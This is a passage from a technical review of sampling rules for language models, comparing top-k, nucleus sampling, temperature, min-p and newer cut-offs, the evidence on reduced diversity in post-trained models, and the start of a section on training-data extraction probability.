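Two studies from 2020 applied this method to decoding rules and paid people to rate the text. Nadeem and colleagues had the same small news-trained GPT-2 as in their experiments above complete sentences from their first ten tokens. They recruited 602 crowdworkers to rate how likely each sentence was to appear in a news article, on a scale from 0 to 5. For each setting, they collected 25 ratings on each of 200 sentences and kept the 20 from the workers who took longest. They assessed diversity using Self-BLEU and the entropy measure described earlier.

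Top-k, nucleus sampling and temperature produced text of about the same quality when set to give the same diversity, according to both the human raters and the automatic scores. The settings below, which the researchers matched on Self-BLEU, give a rough conversion between the three rules for this model.

| Diversity | Top-k | Nucleus | Temperature alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower | k = 15 | p = 0.65 | T = 0.7 |
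| Higher | k = 30 | p = 0.80 | T = 0.85 |

Adding a temperature to top-k moved the result along the same quality-diversity curve and gave no extra benefit. Top-k with k = 500 and T = 0.8 performed much like plain top-k with k = 30. Nadeem and colleagues also tried a version of top-k that picks a new random k at every step, up to a fixed maximum, and it did as well as the other methods. A random k ignores the context, so this suggests that nucleus sampling gains little from adapting the cutoff to each context, at least in sentences of 40 to 50 tokens from a small model.

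Zhang, Duckworth and colleagues (2020), in *Trading Off Diversity and Quality in Natural Language Generation*, ran a larger comparison and found one exception. They used 48 prompts from web pages and a GPT-2 model with 774 million parameters to generate nearly 10,000 completions of exactly 30 tokens, using four decoding methods at five settings each. Raters graded completions of the same prompt five at a time, and the researchers converted the grades into more than 38,000 pairwise comparisons. A completion gained a point for each win, lost one for each loss, and got nothing for a tie.

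Full sampling had the highest entropy and the lowest ratings. Top-k, nucleus sampling and temperature had similar ratings over a wide range of entropy. Their ratings differed only at low entropy, where the settings are strict. Nucleus sampling did best there, followed by top-k and then temperature. This is likely because a low p leaves one candidate where the model is nearly sure of the next token, so sampling is random only where several tokens are reasonable. Top-k with k = 5 always keeps four alternatives to the most likely token, and temperature excludes no tokens.

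Human judgement of short texts is noisy. When Zhang and colleagues had five people rate the same tasks, Fleiss's kappa for the pairwise preferences was 0.196, on a scale where 0 is agreement no better than chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Averages over many comparisons can still be reliable, but a small difference between two rules could easily go undetected.

In the same study, raters graded 100 sentences that covered a wide range of likelihood under the model. Grades rose with likelihood up to a point and then fell. In the paper's examples, a continuation of a football report with a log-probability of −74 reads normally, while one with −14 starts to repeat the prompt. Zhang and colleagues call this the likelihood trap. It limits how far anyone should lower a threshold, even if they care only about quality.

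They also tested a rule that avoids rescaling at each step. It samples complete sentences from the full distribution, keeps the likelier ones more often, and discards the few likely enough to fall into the trap. Human raters ranked it below all the other methods. Caccia and colleagues had found that a similar procedure gave a slightly better trade-off between quality and diversity than temperature did at low diversity, but they measured quality with a language model's scores, which may favour the likely sentences that the procedure selects. The human result agrees with the experiment by Gareev and colleagues, in which rescaling once for the whole text also did worse than rescaling at every step.

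### Which setting comes closest to human text

If several rules lie on the same curve, a user still has to choose a point on it. For a writer of stories or a maker of synthetic text, one sensible target is the point where the outputs as a set look most like human writing. Pillutla, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021), in *MAUVE*, built the measure that researchers now often use for this. It works in four steps:

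1. Collect a set of human texts and a set of model texts, 5,000 of them per setting in their experiments.
2. Use a language model to convert each text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that similar texts get similar lists.
3. Sort all the texts together into 500 clusters of similar ones, and find the share of the human texts (P) and of the model texts (Q) in each cluster.
4. Compare the two sets of shares.

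KL divergence would be infinite here whenever a cluster contained texts of only one kind. MAUVE therefore compares each set of shares with a blend of the two, $M_\lambda = \lambda P + (1-\lambda)Q$, and plots the point

$$\big(e^{-c\,\mathrm{KL}(Q \| M_\lambda)},\; e^{-c\,\mathrm{KL}(P \| M_\lambda)}\big)$$

for every λ between 0 and 1, with c = 5. The first coordinate drops when the model writes kinds of text that people don't write, and the second drops when it misses kinds that people do write. The score is the area under the resulting curve. It reaches 1 only if the two sets of shares are identical.

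Pillutla and colleagues applied MAUVE to continuations of web text generated by the four sizes of GPT-2. For nucleus sampling, they tried p = 0.9, 0.92, 0.95 and 0.99 and reported the best.

| GPT-2 size | Greedy | Full sampling | Best nucleus setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.008 | 0.589 | 0.878 (p = 0.9) |
| Medium | 0.012 | 0.373 | 0.915 (p = 0.9) |
| Large | 0.012 | 0.845 | 0.936 (p = 0.95) |
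| XL | 0.016 | 0.882 | 0.940 (p = 0.95) |

Truncation helped the two larger models much less than the two smaller ones, and the larger models did best with a looser threshold. This fits the idea that truncation mainly corrects errors in the tail of the distribution, since a better model has fewer of them. The comparison slightly favours nucleus sampling, because its result is the best of four settings, while full sampling has only one. In a finer sweep on GPT-2 Large, the best settings were p = 0.95 for nucleus sampling and anything from k = 100 to k = 1,000 for top-k.

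On news articles, nucleus sampling lost almost all of its advantage over full sampling. The smallest model in Grover, a family built to write news, scored 0.701 with the best nucleus setting and 0.700 with full sampling. The largest scored 0.813 and 0.808, respectively. The middle-sized model did better with full sampling, scoring 0.794 compared with 0.750 for the best nucleus setting.

The results cover stories that a fine-tuned GPT-2 Medium wrote at several thresholds. The classifier column shows how often a trained classifier correctly distinguished the model's stories from human ones, so lower is better and 50% is chance.

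| Rule | Self-BLEU | Classifier accuracy | MAUVE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human text | 0.571 | – | – |
| Full sampling | 0.518 | 78.1% | 0.905 |
| Top-k, k = 500 | 0.576 | 69.7% | 0.919 |
| Nucleus, p = 0.95 | 0.589 | 68.6% | 0.920 |
| Nucleus, p = 0.92 | 0.620 | 72.0% | 0.901 |
| Top-k, k = 100 | 0.631 | 78.2% | 0.884 |
| Nucleus, p = 0.9 | 0.637 | 75.2% | 0.887 |
| Greedy | 0.742 | 99.7% | 0.005 |

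Top-k with k = 500 and nucleus sampling with p = 0.95 have similar Self-BLEU and almost identical MAUVE scores, as do k = 100 and p = 0.9. Nucleus text was slightly harder for the classifier to detect in both pairs. Together with the two human studies, these results are fairly strong evidence that the choice between top-k and nucleus sampling matters much less than the strictness of the setting, except when the setting is very strict. The table also shows that the useful range can be narrow. A mild cut brought these stories closer to human ones than full sampling did, while p = 0.9 and k = 100 moved them slightly further away.

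Pillutla and colleagues then asked 214 crowdworkers to compare pairs of web-text continuations, some of them written by humans. They fitted a model that gives each source a score w, such that source i beats source j with probability $1/(1+e^{-(w_i-w_j)/100})$. The published scores imply that, when asked which continuation a person was more likely to have written, raters would choose GPT-2 XL with nucleus sampling at p = 0.95 over the same model with full sampling about 52% of the time. For GPT-2 Medium, the figure is 57%. When asked which continuation made more sense, they would choose the XL model's nucleus text 56% of the time. Raters could record a tie, which the researchers settled at random, and this pulls all the figures towards 50%. Even so, the preference for a cut-off is modest for the best of these models.

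Human scores and MAUVE gave nearly the same ranking of the eight combinations of model and sampling rule, with a rank correlation of 0.95. They differed in how much the sampling rule affected the score. GPT-2 Medium with nucleus sampling scored higher on MAUVE than GPT-2 XL with full sampling (0.915 against 0.882), but human raters ranked the two in the opposite order.

### Less variety to begin with

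All of these experiments used base models, which have learned only to predict text. Before releasing a base model as an assistant, companies now post-train it on example answers and on ratings of its own answers. Learning to predict text makes a model spread its probability widely, but training on ratings does not unless the developers add a penalty for narrow output. If one answer to a question earns the highest rating, the model does best by always giving that answer.

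Caccia and colleagues saw an early version of this effect in their GANs, which also learned from a reward, in their case the classifier's output. The generator's entropy dropped sharply as soon as training on this reward began. Its sentences looked better partly because of that drop, and lowering the temperature of the original model worked at least as well. *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity* (2025) states the modern finding in its title, where "aligned" means post-trained. Banayeeanzade, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling More, Getting Less*, cite several other studies in which heavily post-trained models were the least varied. They also report that 59% of a set of stories by GPT-4 begin with "Once upon a time", and that GPT-5.5 repeatedly answers "Valparaíso, Chile" when asked to name a random city.

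*Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) sampled 50 answers from each of 25 models to each of 100 open-ended requests, at T = 1 with p = 0.9. The requests came from real conversations with chatbots and included asking for a motto or a product description. The paper measured the similarity between the embeddings of every pair of answers to the same request. Similarity is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction, and random pairs of answers to different requests scored between 0.1 and 0.2. Answers from one model to one request had an average similarity above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Between different models, the average similarity ranged from 0.71 to 0.82 depending on the pair, and two versions of Alibaba's Qwen produced an identical motto.

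Jiang and colleagues then tried looser sampling. They raised the temperature to 2 and replaced the nucleus cut with min-p, which discards tokens whose probability is below a set fraction of the top token's, in this case a tenth. If the program applies temperature first, as most do by default, a temperature of 2 takes the square root of every ratio between probabilities, so min-p admitted tokens down to a hundredth as likely as the top one at T = 1. Even so, 61.2% of the similarities were above 0.8. Neither experiment used plain full sampling, but the second was in some ways looser.

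### How strong the evidence for narrowing is

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, accept that the question is important but dispute the measurements, mainly the baseline. Two answers to the same request share a topic, a format and much of their vocabulary, so their embeddings will be similar even if the ideas differ. When they collected pairs of answers to the same request that expressed different ideas, the typical similarity was already 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of the pairs exceeded 0.8. Jiang and colleagues themselves describe their random pairs as a reference for the scale, not a matched baseline.

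Some of the effect remained, as pairs of answers to the same request exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often as pairs with different ideas. Nobody in this exchange has measured how alike the answers of 50 people would be, so we don't know how large the gap between models and people is on these requests.

The other dispute concerns the request "Write a metaphor about time". Jiang and colleagues plotted 1,250 answers from 25 models in two dimensions and saw two prominent groups, one comparing time to a river and a smaller one comparing it to a weaver. Schaeffer and colleagues repeated the exercise with 15 newer models at the same temperature and p, and had another language model label what each answer compared time to. Of the 750 answers, 80.5% used a river, 18.4% a sculptor, 16.4% a pickpocket and 13.6% a weaver. These shares add up to more than 100% because 132 answers offered several metaphors.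 Among the 617 answers that settled on one, 85.1% chose the river. In a separate set of 2,150 answers that Jiang and colleagues had collected from 43 open-weight models, 90.2% used the river and 3.3% used weaving.

The two groups of researchers agree that the answers are heavily concentrated on one idea, but Schaeffer and colleagues found many rare alternatives around it instead of a second cluster. Schaeffer and colleagues also tested eleven other subjects, and time was among the least varied of the twelve, so it is a poor guide to how narrow chatbots usually are. If the model already produces other metaphors occasionally, a change at the time of use could make them more common without retraining. Schaeffer and colleagues found that changing the prompt reliably raised the measured diversity.

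Both groups mostly sampled with p = 0.9, which could have hidden some alternatives. An answer usually commits to the river metaphor at a particular token. If the model gives that token a probability of 90% or more, the nucleus contains nothing else, so sampling cannot choose another metaphor at that point, however many times someone asks.

### What this leaves for a threshold to do

Banayeeanzade and colleagues examined the next-token distributions of current models. In their illustration from Qwen3.5, an open-weight model, a few suitable tokens hold nearly all the probability, and a very long tail contains the remaining suitable tokens mixed with unsuitable ones. A threshold can do little with a distribution of this shape. Suppose a user asks for a random city, each city is a single token, and the model gives 97% to one city, 2% in total to 100 other cities, and 1% in total to 100,000 unsuitable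 tokens.

| Setting | Favourite city | Other cities | Unsuitable tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full sampling | 97% | 2% | 1% |
| Nucleus, p = 0.9 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Top-k, k = 101 | 98% | 2% | 0% |
| T = 2, no cut-off | 2.9% | 4.2% | 92.9% |
| T = 2, then nucleus, p = 0.9 | 3.2% | 4.6% | 92.2% |
| T = 2, then top-k, k = 101 | 41.1% | 58.9% | 0% |

At T = 1, the threshold hardly matters, because the strictest and loosest settings differ only in the last 2% of variety. Raising the temperature mostly moves probability to the unsuitable tokens, as in the simplified model that Verine and colleagues analysed. Nucleus sampling then fails because those tokens make up most of the probability it has to collect. Only top-k still works, and only because the example ranks every real city above every unsuitable token and sets k to the right number. Real models don't separate the two groups so cleanly,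 which limits every rule of this kind, as the next section explains.

Model providers mostly steer users away from high temperatures. La Rosa collected the default settings in July 2026. The reference pages for OpenAI's chat-completions interface and Anthropic's messages interface give a default temperature of 1.0. llama.cpp uses 0.8, Meta's configuration file for Llama 3.1 8B sets 0.6, and Mistral's model pages suggest 0.15 for its instruction-following models. A temperature of 0.15 has most of the effect of a cut-off, because a token that was half as likely as the top one becomes about a hundredth as likely.

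Anyone running an open-weight model can also combine a cut-off with temperature sampling. La Rosa tested whether this improves accuracy at ordinary temperatures, using 50 each of the mathematics and exam questions mentioned earlier. He tested each cut-off separately, including top-k with k = 40 and nucleus sampling with p = 0.95. For the six models that had a full set of results and kept their accuracy as the temperature rose, no cut-off clearly beat plain temperature sampling at T = 0.7 or T = 1. The largest gain in any comparison was 3.3 percentage points, though there were too few questions to rule out a gain of up to 9 points.

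Six of the thirteen models tested were much more fragile. Raising the temperature from T = 0.7 to T = 1.3 lowered their accuracy on the exam questions by 17 to 38 points, nearly always because the text ran on to the length limit or never stated an answer. Post-training also affected the size of the drop. Llama 3.1 8B lost 38 points, while Hermes 3, which has the same base model but different post-training, lost 19. For the fragile models that went through the full set of tests, every cut-off helped at T = 1.3, and the best one brought accuracy back to within six points of its level at T = 0.7. Each task has one right answer, so these results measure only how well a cut-off protects against bad tokens. They don't measure diversity, which matters to a user who wants, for example, fifty different metaphors.

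## Cut-offs that adapt, and the limit on every ranked cut-off

A fixed k keeps the same number of tokens however many good options a context offers, and a fixed p admits too many unlikely tokens at high temperatures. Researchers have proposed rules that set the cut-off at each step from some other feature of the distribution. At ordinary temperatures, these rules perform much like top-k and nucleus sampling. Nearly all of them keep an unbroken run of tokens from the top of the model's ranking, so they cannot include a good token without including every bad token ranked above it.

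### What the newer rules compute

Nucleus sampling sometimes admits thousands of very unlikely tokens to reach its target probability. Epsilon sampling avoids this by discarding every token whose probability is below a fixed floor, ε. But a fixed floor works badly when many tokens are suitable. If 2,000 nouns could come next, each with a probability of 0.05%, a floor of 0.1% excludes them all, and the program has to fall back on a default such as the top token. Eta sampling lowers the floor in such contexts. Its threshold is the smaller of ε and a multiple of $e^{-H}$, where $H = -\sum_v q(v)\ln q(v)$ is the entropy of the distribution (Tan, Wu and Howard, *p-less Sampling*, 2025). For 2,000 equally likely nouns, $e^{-H}$ is 1/2,000, so any multiplier below 1 keeps them all.

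Min-p, which Nguyen, Baker and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Turning Up the Heat*, keeps every token whose probability is at least a fraction f of the top token's. The paper recommends an f between 0.05 and 0.1. In one of its examples, a sentence about rainbows stops just before the word "light", which the model gives a probability of 98.3% at temperature T = 1 but only 34.4% at T = 3. At T = 3, nucleus sampling admits tokens such as "water", "sunshine" and "moisture", while min-p keeps only "light" and "sunlight".

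Baghaei Potraghloo, Azizi and colleagues (2025), in *Top-H Decoding*, object that min-p looks at a single token. Two distributions can have the same top probability, with the remainder spread thinly over many tokens in one and shared among a few strong candidates in the other. Min-p sets the same threshold for both. Top-H instead limits the entropy of the distribution that remains after the cut. It looks for the set S with the most probability, subject to

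$$H(r) \le \alpha\, H(q)$$

where r is the rescaled distribution over S and α is 0.4 by default. The paper proves that finding the best set is NP-hard, meaning that no known algorithm solves it efficiently in general. The program therefore adds tokens in order of rank and stops before the entropy passes the limit.

P-less sampling, from Tan and colleagues, has no parameter to set. It keeps every token whose probability is at least the sum of the squared probabilities, $\sum_v q(v)^2$, which is the average probability of a token drawn from the distribution.

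The table applies these rules to the two made-up distributions from the section on the basic algorithms, and to the four words that could follow "The story begins with" (50%, 25%, 12.5% and 12.5%).

| Rule | Peaked (5 tokens) | Flat (10 tokens) | "The story begins with" (4 tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nucleus, p = 0.9 | 2 | 9 | 4 |
| Min-p, f = 0.1 | 1 | 10 | 4 |
| Top-H, α = 0.4 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| P-less | 1 | 10 | 1 |

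Top-H keeps about $n^{0.4}$ of $n$ equally probable tokens, so it keeps only two of ten and 15 of 1,000. People have criticised a small k for the same fault. Top-H and p-less both become greedy decoding on the story example, where the second most likely word is half as likely as the first.

Min-k, introduced in *Min-k Sampling* (Ding, Li and colleagues, 2026), looks for a sharp drop in the raw scores. It sorts the scores from highest to lowest, divides the drop after each token by that token's rank, and cuts at the largest result. For raw scores of 12, 11.5, 11, 6 and 5.8, the drops are 0.5, 0.5, 5 and 0.2. Dividing by rank gives 0.5, 0.25, 1.67 and 0.05, so the rule keeps three tokens. If the scores fall in equal steps, the first result is the largest and the rule keeps only the top token. A second formula can raise the number kept, but at its default setting it does so only if the top token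 is at most about 4.5 times as likely as the least likely token in the vocabulary. That should almost never happen, which probably explains why Ding and colleagues found that changing the rule's one parameter made little difference.

Locally typical sampling, which Ding and colleagues also describe, is the exception because it does not rank tokens by probability. It favours tokens whose surprisal, $-\log q(v)$, is close to the entropy, to try to keep the flow of information steady. In the story example, the entropy is 1.75 bits. The word "a" has a surprisal of 1 bit and "the" has 2 bits, so "the" is the more typical choice although "a" is twice as likely.

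### Stable at high temperatures, but how varied?

Most of the newer rules aim to keep text coherent at high temperatures. If temperature is applied before the cut-off, min-p keeps tokens with at least $f^T$ times the top token's original probability, which for f = 0.1 is a thousandth at T = 3. Its candidate set still grows with temperature, but more slowly than the nucleus. Top-k keeps the same tokens at every temperature, but samples them more evenly as temperature rises. Min-k also keeps the same tokens, because dividing every score by T scales all the drops by the same factor. The same is true of top-nσ, an earlier rule that keeps tokens whose raw scores are within n standard deviations of the highest.

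Ding and colleagues measured the accuracy of Llama 3 8B on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems:

| Rule | T = 1 | T = 2 | T = 3 | T = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-k, k = 20 | 75.4% | 54.1% | 9.9% | 0% |
| Nucleus, p = 0.9 | 76.3% | 46.6% | 2.5% | 0% |
| Min-p, f = 0.1 | 75.4% | 62.7% | 28.8% | 0% |
| Top-nσ, n = 1 | 75.4% | 73.7% | 72.6% | 73.8% |
| Min-k | 77.4% | 76.7% | 76.0% | 74.8% |

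At T = 1 the five rules are within about two points of each other. At T = 10 the difference is very large, but greedy decoding would also be stable there. A token that was 1,000 times less likely than the top one becomes half as likely as the top one at T = 10. A model that samples this evenly and still solves three in four problems must nearly always be choosing from a single candidate, or from several that are equally harmless. Min-k's results on creative writing are consistent with this. A model acting as judge preferred its text to greedy text 58.6% of the time at T = 1 but 52.8% at T = 10, where 50% means no preference. These tests measure accuracy and preference, so they don't show how varied the text is.

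Tan and colleagues measured variety with a score based on repeated word sequences. On a set of science questions, the score for p-less text barely rose, from 0.63 at T = 0.5 to 0.64 at T = 2. Nucleus sampling reached 1.00 at T = 2, but its accuracy had collapsed. A rule that cancels the effect of temperature therefore prevents the loss of accuracy at high temperatures, but also the variety users wanted from them.

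### The dispute over min-p

Nguyen and colleagues claimed that min-p improves both quality and diversity, especially at high temperatures. Their main accuracy tests used Mistral 7B. On GSM8K at T = 1, min-p scored 30.9%, nucleus sampling with p = 0.9 scored 27.7%, and sampling with no cut-off scored 17.5%. But nucleus sampling had the best score at any temperature, 36.1% at T = 0.7, where min-p scored 35.2%.

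They also used GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Between T = 0.7 and T = 3, min-p scored from 24.6% to 29.2%, while nucleus sampling fell from 29.0% to 0.5%. Each question has four options, so blind guessing would score 25%. Min-p therefore kept the model able to name an option at T = 3, but we can infer little about its reasoning from these scores.

The min-p paper earned an oral presentation at ICLR 2025, a leading machine-learning conference. In a blog post, *Min-p, Max Exaggeration*, Schaeffer (2025) says that a doctoral student at Stanford spent three months trying to improve on min-p and came to think that all the rules were roughly equal, and that he could make any of them win by choosing which results to present. Schaeffer, Kazdan and Denisov-Blanch (2025) then reanalysed the original data and ran new tests in a paper of the same title.

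Schaeffer and colleagues began with the human study, in which participants read sets of three stories by Llama 3 70B and rated each set's quality and diversity from 1 to 10. Fifty-four participants gave usable answers. Schaeffer and colleagues found that the original paper had left out a third of the scores, those for sampling with no cut-off. It had also pooled every setting into one statistical test, including one where nucleus sampling used p = 0.1. At that threshold, the nucleus holds only one token whenever the most likely token has a probability of at least 10%. Raters gave those stories 2.4 or less for diversity.

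Schaeffer and colleagues instead ran 12 tests on the settings meant to give high diversity. Five favoured min-p at the 5% level. After they corrected for running 12 tests, only one did, in which min-p had higher quality than sampling with no cut-off at T = 3.

The study's ratings were noisy. Participants rated sampling with no cut-off twice, once alongside the low-diversity settings and once alongside the high-diversity ones, although it has no threshold to change between the two. At T = 1, its quality scores were 7.55 and 7.96. That gap is larger than min-p's lead over sampling with no cut-off in the high-diversity group, which was 0.06 at T = 1 and 0.13 at T = 2.

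Schaeffer and colleagues also tested whether min-p's accuracy gains remain when every sampling rule is tuned equally. They tested nine models on GSM8K, most in both base and post-trained versions, with four sampling rules, 31 temperatures and, for each cut-off, six thresholds. For each rule they drew the same number of settings at random and recorded the best score. Min-p matched the other rules or did slightly worse. When they repeated the test with the standard prompt format, min-p beat the other rules for 2 of 12 models.

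In response, Nguyen and colleagues revised the paper to add the missing scores, withdraw a claim that 54,000 software projects used min-p, and describe the participants' comments as varied. They also reported a second human study, which they said reinforced the findings. Schaeffer and colleagues drew the opposite conclusion from the new data, because min-p led only at settings where every rule scored worse than it could at a lower temperature.

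The revised paper also defends its comparison at fixed temperatures, reasonably arguing that users typically pick a temperature and keep it. Users who stay at T = 2 do better with min-p than with nucleus sampling, but those who can lower the temperature gain little or nothing from min-p. The equal-tuning test compared only the best accuracy, so it doesn't show whether min-p gives more diversity at the same accuracy. Nguyen and colleagues plotted 20 settings of each rule on GSM8K and found that it did, but they tested only one model on one task.

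### Where a cut-off starts to help

La Rosa found no clear benefit from cut-offs at ordinary temperatures for models that kept their accuracy, but cut-offs did help at higher temperatures. He raised the temperature to 2.0 for three models and counted a model as collapsed when its accuracy fell below half its level at T = 0.7. All three collapsed without a cut-off, and they did so sooner on the exam questions, which need longer answers. Nucleus sampling delayed the collapse in half of the model-task combinations, and min-p delayed it further. No model collapsed with top-nσ.

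The gains closely followed the losses. By T = 1, Llama 3.1 8B had already lost 8 points on the exam questions, and min-p and top-nσ each recovered about 11. Cut-offs mostly prevent gibberish, not wrong reasoning. La Rosa had a language model label 152 outputs without giving it their temperatures. Among the Llama 3.1 outputs that reached the length limit, it labelled all those at T = 1.3 as degenerate and all those at T = 0.7 as coherent but cut short.

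This fits the results on both sides of the min-p dispute. The original gains came mostly from temperatures of 1.5 and above, where models collapse, and the equal-tuning test allowed lower temperatures for every rule. La Rosa's evidence is narrow, though, because the exam questions in the main tests were all about business.

### Good tokens far down the ranking

All the cut-off rules compared in these disputes keep the top-ranked tokens and differ only in where they stop. Banayeeanzade and colleagues asked how well any such rule could do, even one that chose the perfect stopping point at every step. The answer depends on whether the model's distribution is what they call order-calibrated, meaning that every valid token is at least as probable as every invalid one. A token is valid if it can still lead to an acceptable output.

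To test this, they took a prompt and a partial answer, forced the model to continue with a particular token, and let greedy decoding finish the text. A second language model then scored the result from 1 to 10 for grammar, meaning and overall quality, and they set the threshold for a valid token at 9. The examples below come from Qwen3.5, which had begun a short story with "In". Some tokens are fragments that join onto that word.

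| Rank | Token | How the story begins | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2045 | In 2045, the last library | 10 |
| 43 | edible | Inedible, the clock on the wall | 8 |
| 201 | Obsidian | In Obsidian City, the streetlamps | 10 |
| 507 | ebriated | Inebriated by the scent of rain | 10 |
| 508 | a Chinese word | In (Chinese word) of a forgotten clock tower | 5 |
| 23,606 | gone | In gone, the clock struck thirteen | 7 |
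| 35,007 | Darth | In Darth Vader's castle | 10 |

A cut-off that reached "Darth" would also keep tens of thousands of other tokens, including "gone" and the Chinese word. When Banayeeanzade and colleagues moved the cut-off down the ranking at a story-writing step, the share of kept tokens that were valid dropped sharply near the top, while coverage of the valid tokens kept rising slowly, even tens of thousands of places down. They then tested three steps in a row, with 100 candidates at each, and let the cut-off vary freely from one partial text to the next. Even with the best possible cut-offs, there was a trade-off between precision and recall, and it worsened with each step. Larger models did only slightly better. At a precision of 0.8, recall was low and did not rise steadily with model size.

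These measurements rely on the judge, which agreed with human labels on about 81% of 100 texts and with a stronger model, GPT-5.4, about 73% of the time. Suppose a model ranked every valid token first, but the judge mislabelled a random fifth of all tokens. Some top tokens would look invalid and some tail tokens would look valid, so precision would fall early and coverage would rise slowly, much as in the experiment. The story examples show that real rankings are imperfect, but the judge's errors probably make them look worse than they are. Greedy completion seems to be a smaller problem, because the curves barely changed when the researchers sampled ten completions per token instead.

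### Why small losses multiply

Banayeeanzade and colleagues also proved a theorem about what happens to these losses over a long text. Sequence-level precision, Prec, is the chance that a generated text is valid. Sequence-level recall, Rec, is the share of all valid texts that the rule can still produce. Both are products over the steps:

$$\mathrm{Prec} = \prod_t \alpha_t, \qquad \mathrm{Rec} = \prod_t \beta_t$$

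Here $\alpha_t$ is the average share of the tokens kept at step t that are valid, and $\beta_t$ is the average share of the remaining valid texts that survive the cut there. A step is hard if high precision always costs recall. In symbols, there are positive constants η and ρ such that any cut-off with $-\ln \alpha_t \le \eta$ has $-\ln \beta_t \ge \rho$. If m steps are hard and the rule achieves $\mathrm{Prec} \ge 1 - \delta$, then

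$$\mathrm{Rec} \le (1-\delta)^{-\rho/\eta}\, e^{-\rho m}$$

If a rule nearly always produces valid text, the share of valid texts it can reach shrinks exponentially with the number of hard steps. High precision over the whole text limits the total precision lost across steps, and each hard step with poor precision adds more than η to that total. Only a few hard steps can therefore be imprecise, and all the others must lose recall.

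For example, suppose a text has 100 hard steps, and at each of them any cut-off with at least 95% precision discards at least 10% of the remaining valid texts. If the rule must produce a valid text 80% of the time, at most four hard steps can fall below 95% precision. Each of the other steps, at least 96 of them, discards at least 10% of the valid texts that remain, so the rule can reach at most about 0.004% of all valid texts.

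The theorem covers any cut-off that follows the ranking, however it adapts. But it assumes that the program draws evenly from the kept tokens, which no rule described so far does. In the earlier random-city example, full sampling gives a real city 99% of the time, while an even draw from the same 100,101 tokens, of which 101 are cities, would do so about 0.1% of the time. Real samplers can therefore keep a long tail while losing much less precision than the theorem implies. The theorem also uses a generous definition of recall, which counts a text as covered if the rule could ever produce it.

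The theorem also takes the hard steps as given. In ordinary prose, many steps have only one sensible continuation, such as the end of a long word, and a cut-off loses nothing at those steps. The experiment showed trade-offs over three steps but did not measure how many hard steps a full page contains.

### What a perfect filter gained

To measure how much variety a ranked cut-off loses in practice, Banayeeanzade and colleagues compared the standard rules with an oracle, a filter that kept only tokens the judge had labelled valid. The oracle filtered only the first two tokens of each answer, and the model then continued normally. For the standard rules, they tried a range of temperatures and thresholds and reported the most diverse result with a validity of at least 0.8. In the table below, embedding diversity is 1 minus the average similarity between the embeddings of pairs of answers, so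 higher is better. A lower Self-BLEU means more varied wording.

| Rule | Embedding diversity | Self-BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle | 0.40 ± 0.15 | 0.69 ± 0.21 |
| Top-k | 0.33 ± 0.14 | 0.71 ± 0.17 |
| Min-p | 0.29 ± 0.13 | 0.80 ± 0.16 |
| Nucleus | 0.25 ± 0.12 | 0.86 ± 0.13 |
| No cut-off | 0.25 ± 0.11 | 0.86 ± 0.12 |

The averages fall in the order the theory predicts, but the error ranges overlap heavily. The oracle's lead over top-k is 0.07, about half of either error range. The oracle's score also depends on the judge's labels. Its first token was drawn evenly from 1,000 valid candidates, so the oracle removed the model's strong bias towards a few tokens as well as the ranking errors, and its lead may come from either change.

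Top-k had the highest average diversity of the standard rules. This is likely because, as in the city example, a fixed k still excludes the far tail at high temperatures, while the nucleus includes it. However, the error ranges in the table are too wide to establish that top-k is better than min-p.

### When the ranking is right and the probabilities are not

A model can rank every valid token above every invalid one and still give output with little variety, because it puts too much probability on a few of the valid tokens. Banayeeanzade and colleagues call this a failure of shape calibration. In a shape-calibrated distribution, each token's probability is proportional to the number of valid outputs that begin with it. When a user asks for a random digit, for example, each of the ten digits should have a probability of 10%.

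They fitted curves to the raw scores of several models and found that the scores fall roughly in a straight line over the top ranks, so the probabilities fall by a roughly constant factor from one rank to the next. Min-k keeps only one token when scores follow this equal-step pattern. They then proved that, when scores have this shape, temperature alone cannot give both high validity and high diversity, even if the ranking is perfect. The proof assumes that the number of valid choices at a given position is the same whatever came before.

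If the ten digits fill the top ten ranks and must hold 99% of the probability, each digit has to be about 0.63 times as likely as the one before. The most likely digit then gets 37% of the probability and the least likely gets 0.6%. This distribution has the same entropy as an even choice among about 5.6 digits, or 56% of the maximum variety. For a sequence of three digits, the variety falls to 18% of the maximum, and for ten digits to 0.3%.

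A cut-off could escape this limit by keeping exactly the valid tokens, because a high temperature would then make their probabilities nearly equal without letting in invalid ones. Banayeeanzade and colleagues tested this on two tasks whose valid answers they could list completely. They included a cut-off that was given the number of valid tokens at each step, but not which tokens were valid, and kept that many from the top of the ranking.

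When Llama 3.1 8B had to name a random US state, this cut-off achieved perfect validity and diversity. The model ranked the valid tokens first at every step, so the cut-off only had to fall after the last valid one. Top-k, nucleus sampling and min-p all fell short, even after a search over temperatures and thresholds. Dozens of words can begin a state's name, but only four can follow "New" and only one can follow "Rhode", so no fixed k fits every step. Fixed values of p and f fail because the probability of the valid tokens also changes from step to step.

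The researchers also asked models from four families for short strings of random digits. A cut-off that used the number of valid tokens often gave near-perfect results, until the researchers added a condition on the sum of the digits. Whether a digit was valid then depended on arithmetic, and the models ranked some invalid digits above valid ones, so even this cut-off fell short. A better stopping rule cannot correct errors in the ranking. Banayeeanzade and colleagues suggest that future decoding rules use information about validity from outside the model's probabilities. For US states, a program could check each token against a list, but no such list exists for good story openings.

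## The chance of reproducing a training sequence under a cut-off

Top-k and nucleus sampling make some training passages impossible to reproduce and others more likely than under full sampling. A cut-off that stops a model from writing an unusual story opening can also stop it from repeating a training record, if it removes one of the record's tokens. But the cut-off also redistributes the removed probability among the tokens it keeps, and a memorised passage consists almost entirely of those.

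### Calculating the extraction probability

Suppose someone gives a model the first 50 tokens of a training passage and hopes to get the next 50. The earlier formula for whole sequences gives the extraction probability. With $q_t$ for the probability of the true token at step t, when all the text before it is also true, and $Z_t$ for the retained mass there, it is

$$E = \begin{cases} \prod_t q_t / Z_t & \text{if the cut-off keeps every true token} \\ 0 & \text{if it discards at least one} \end{cases}$$

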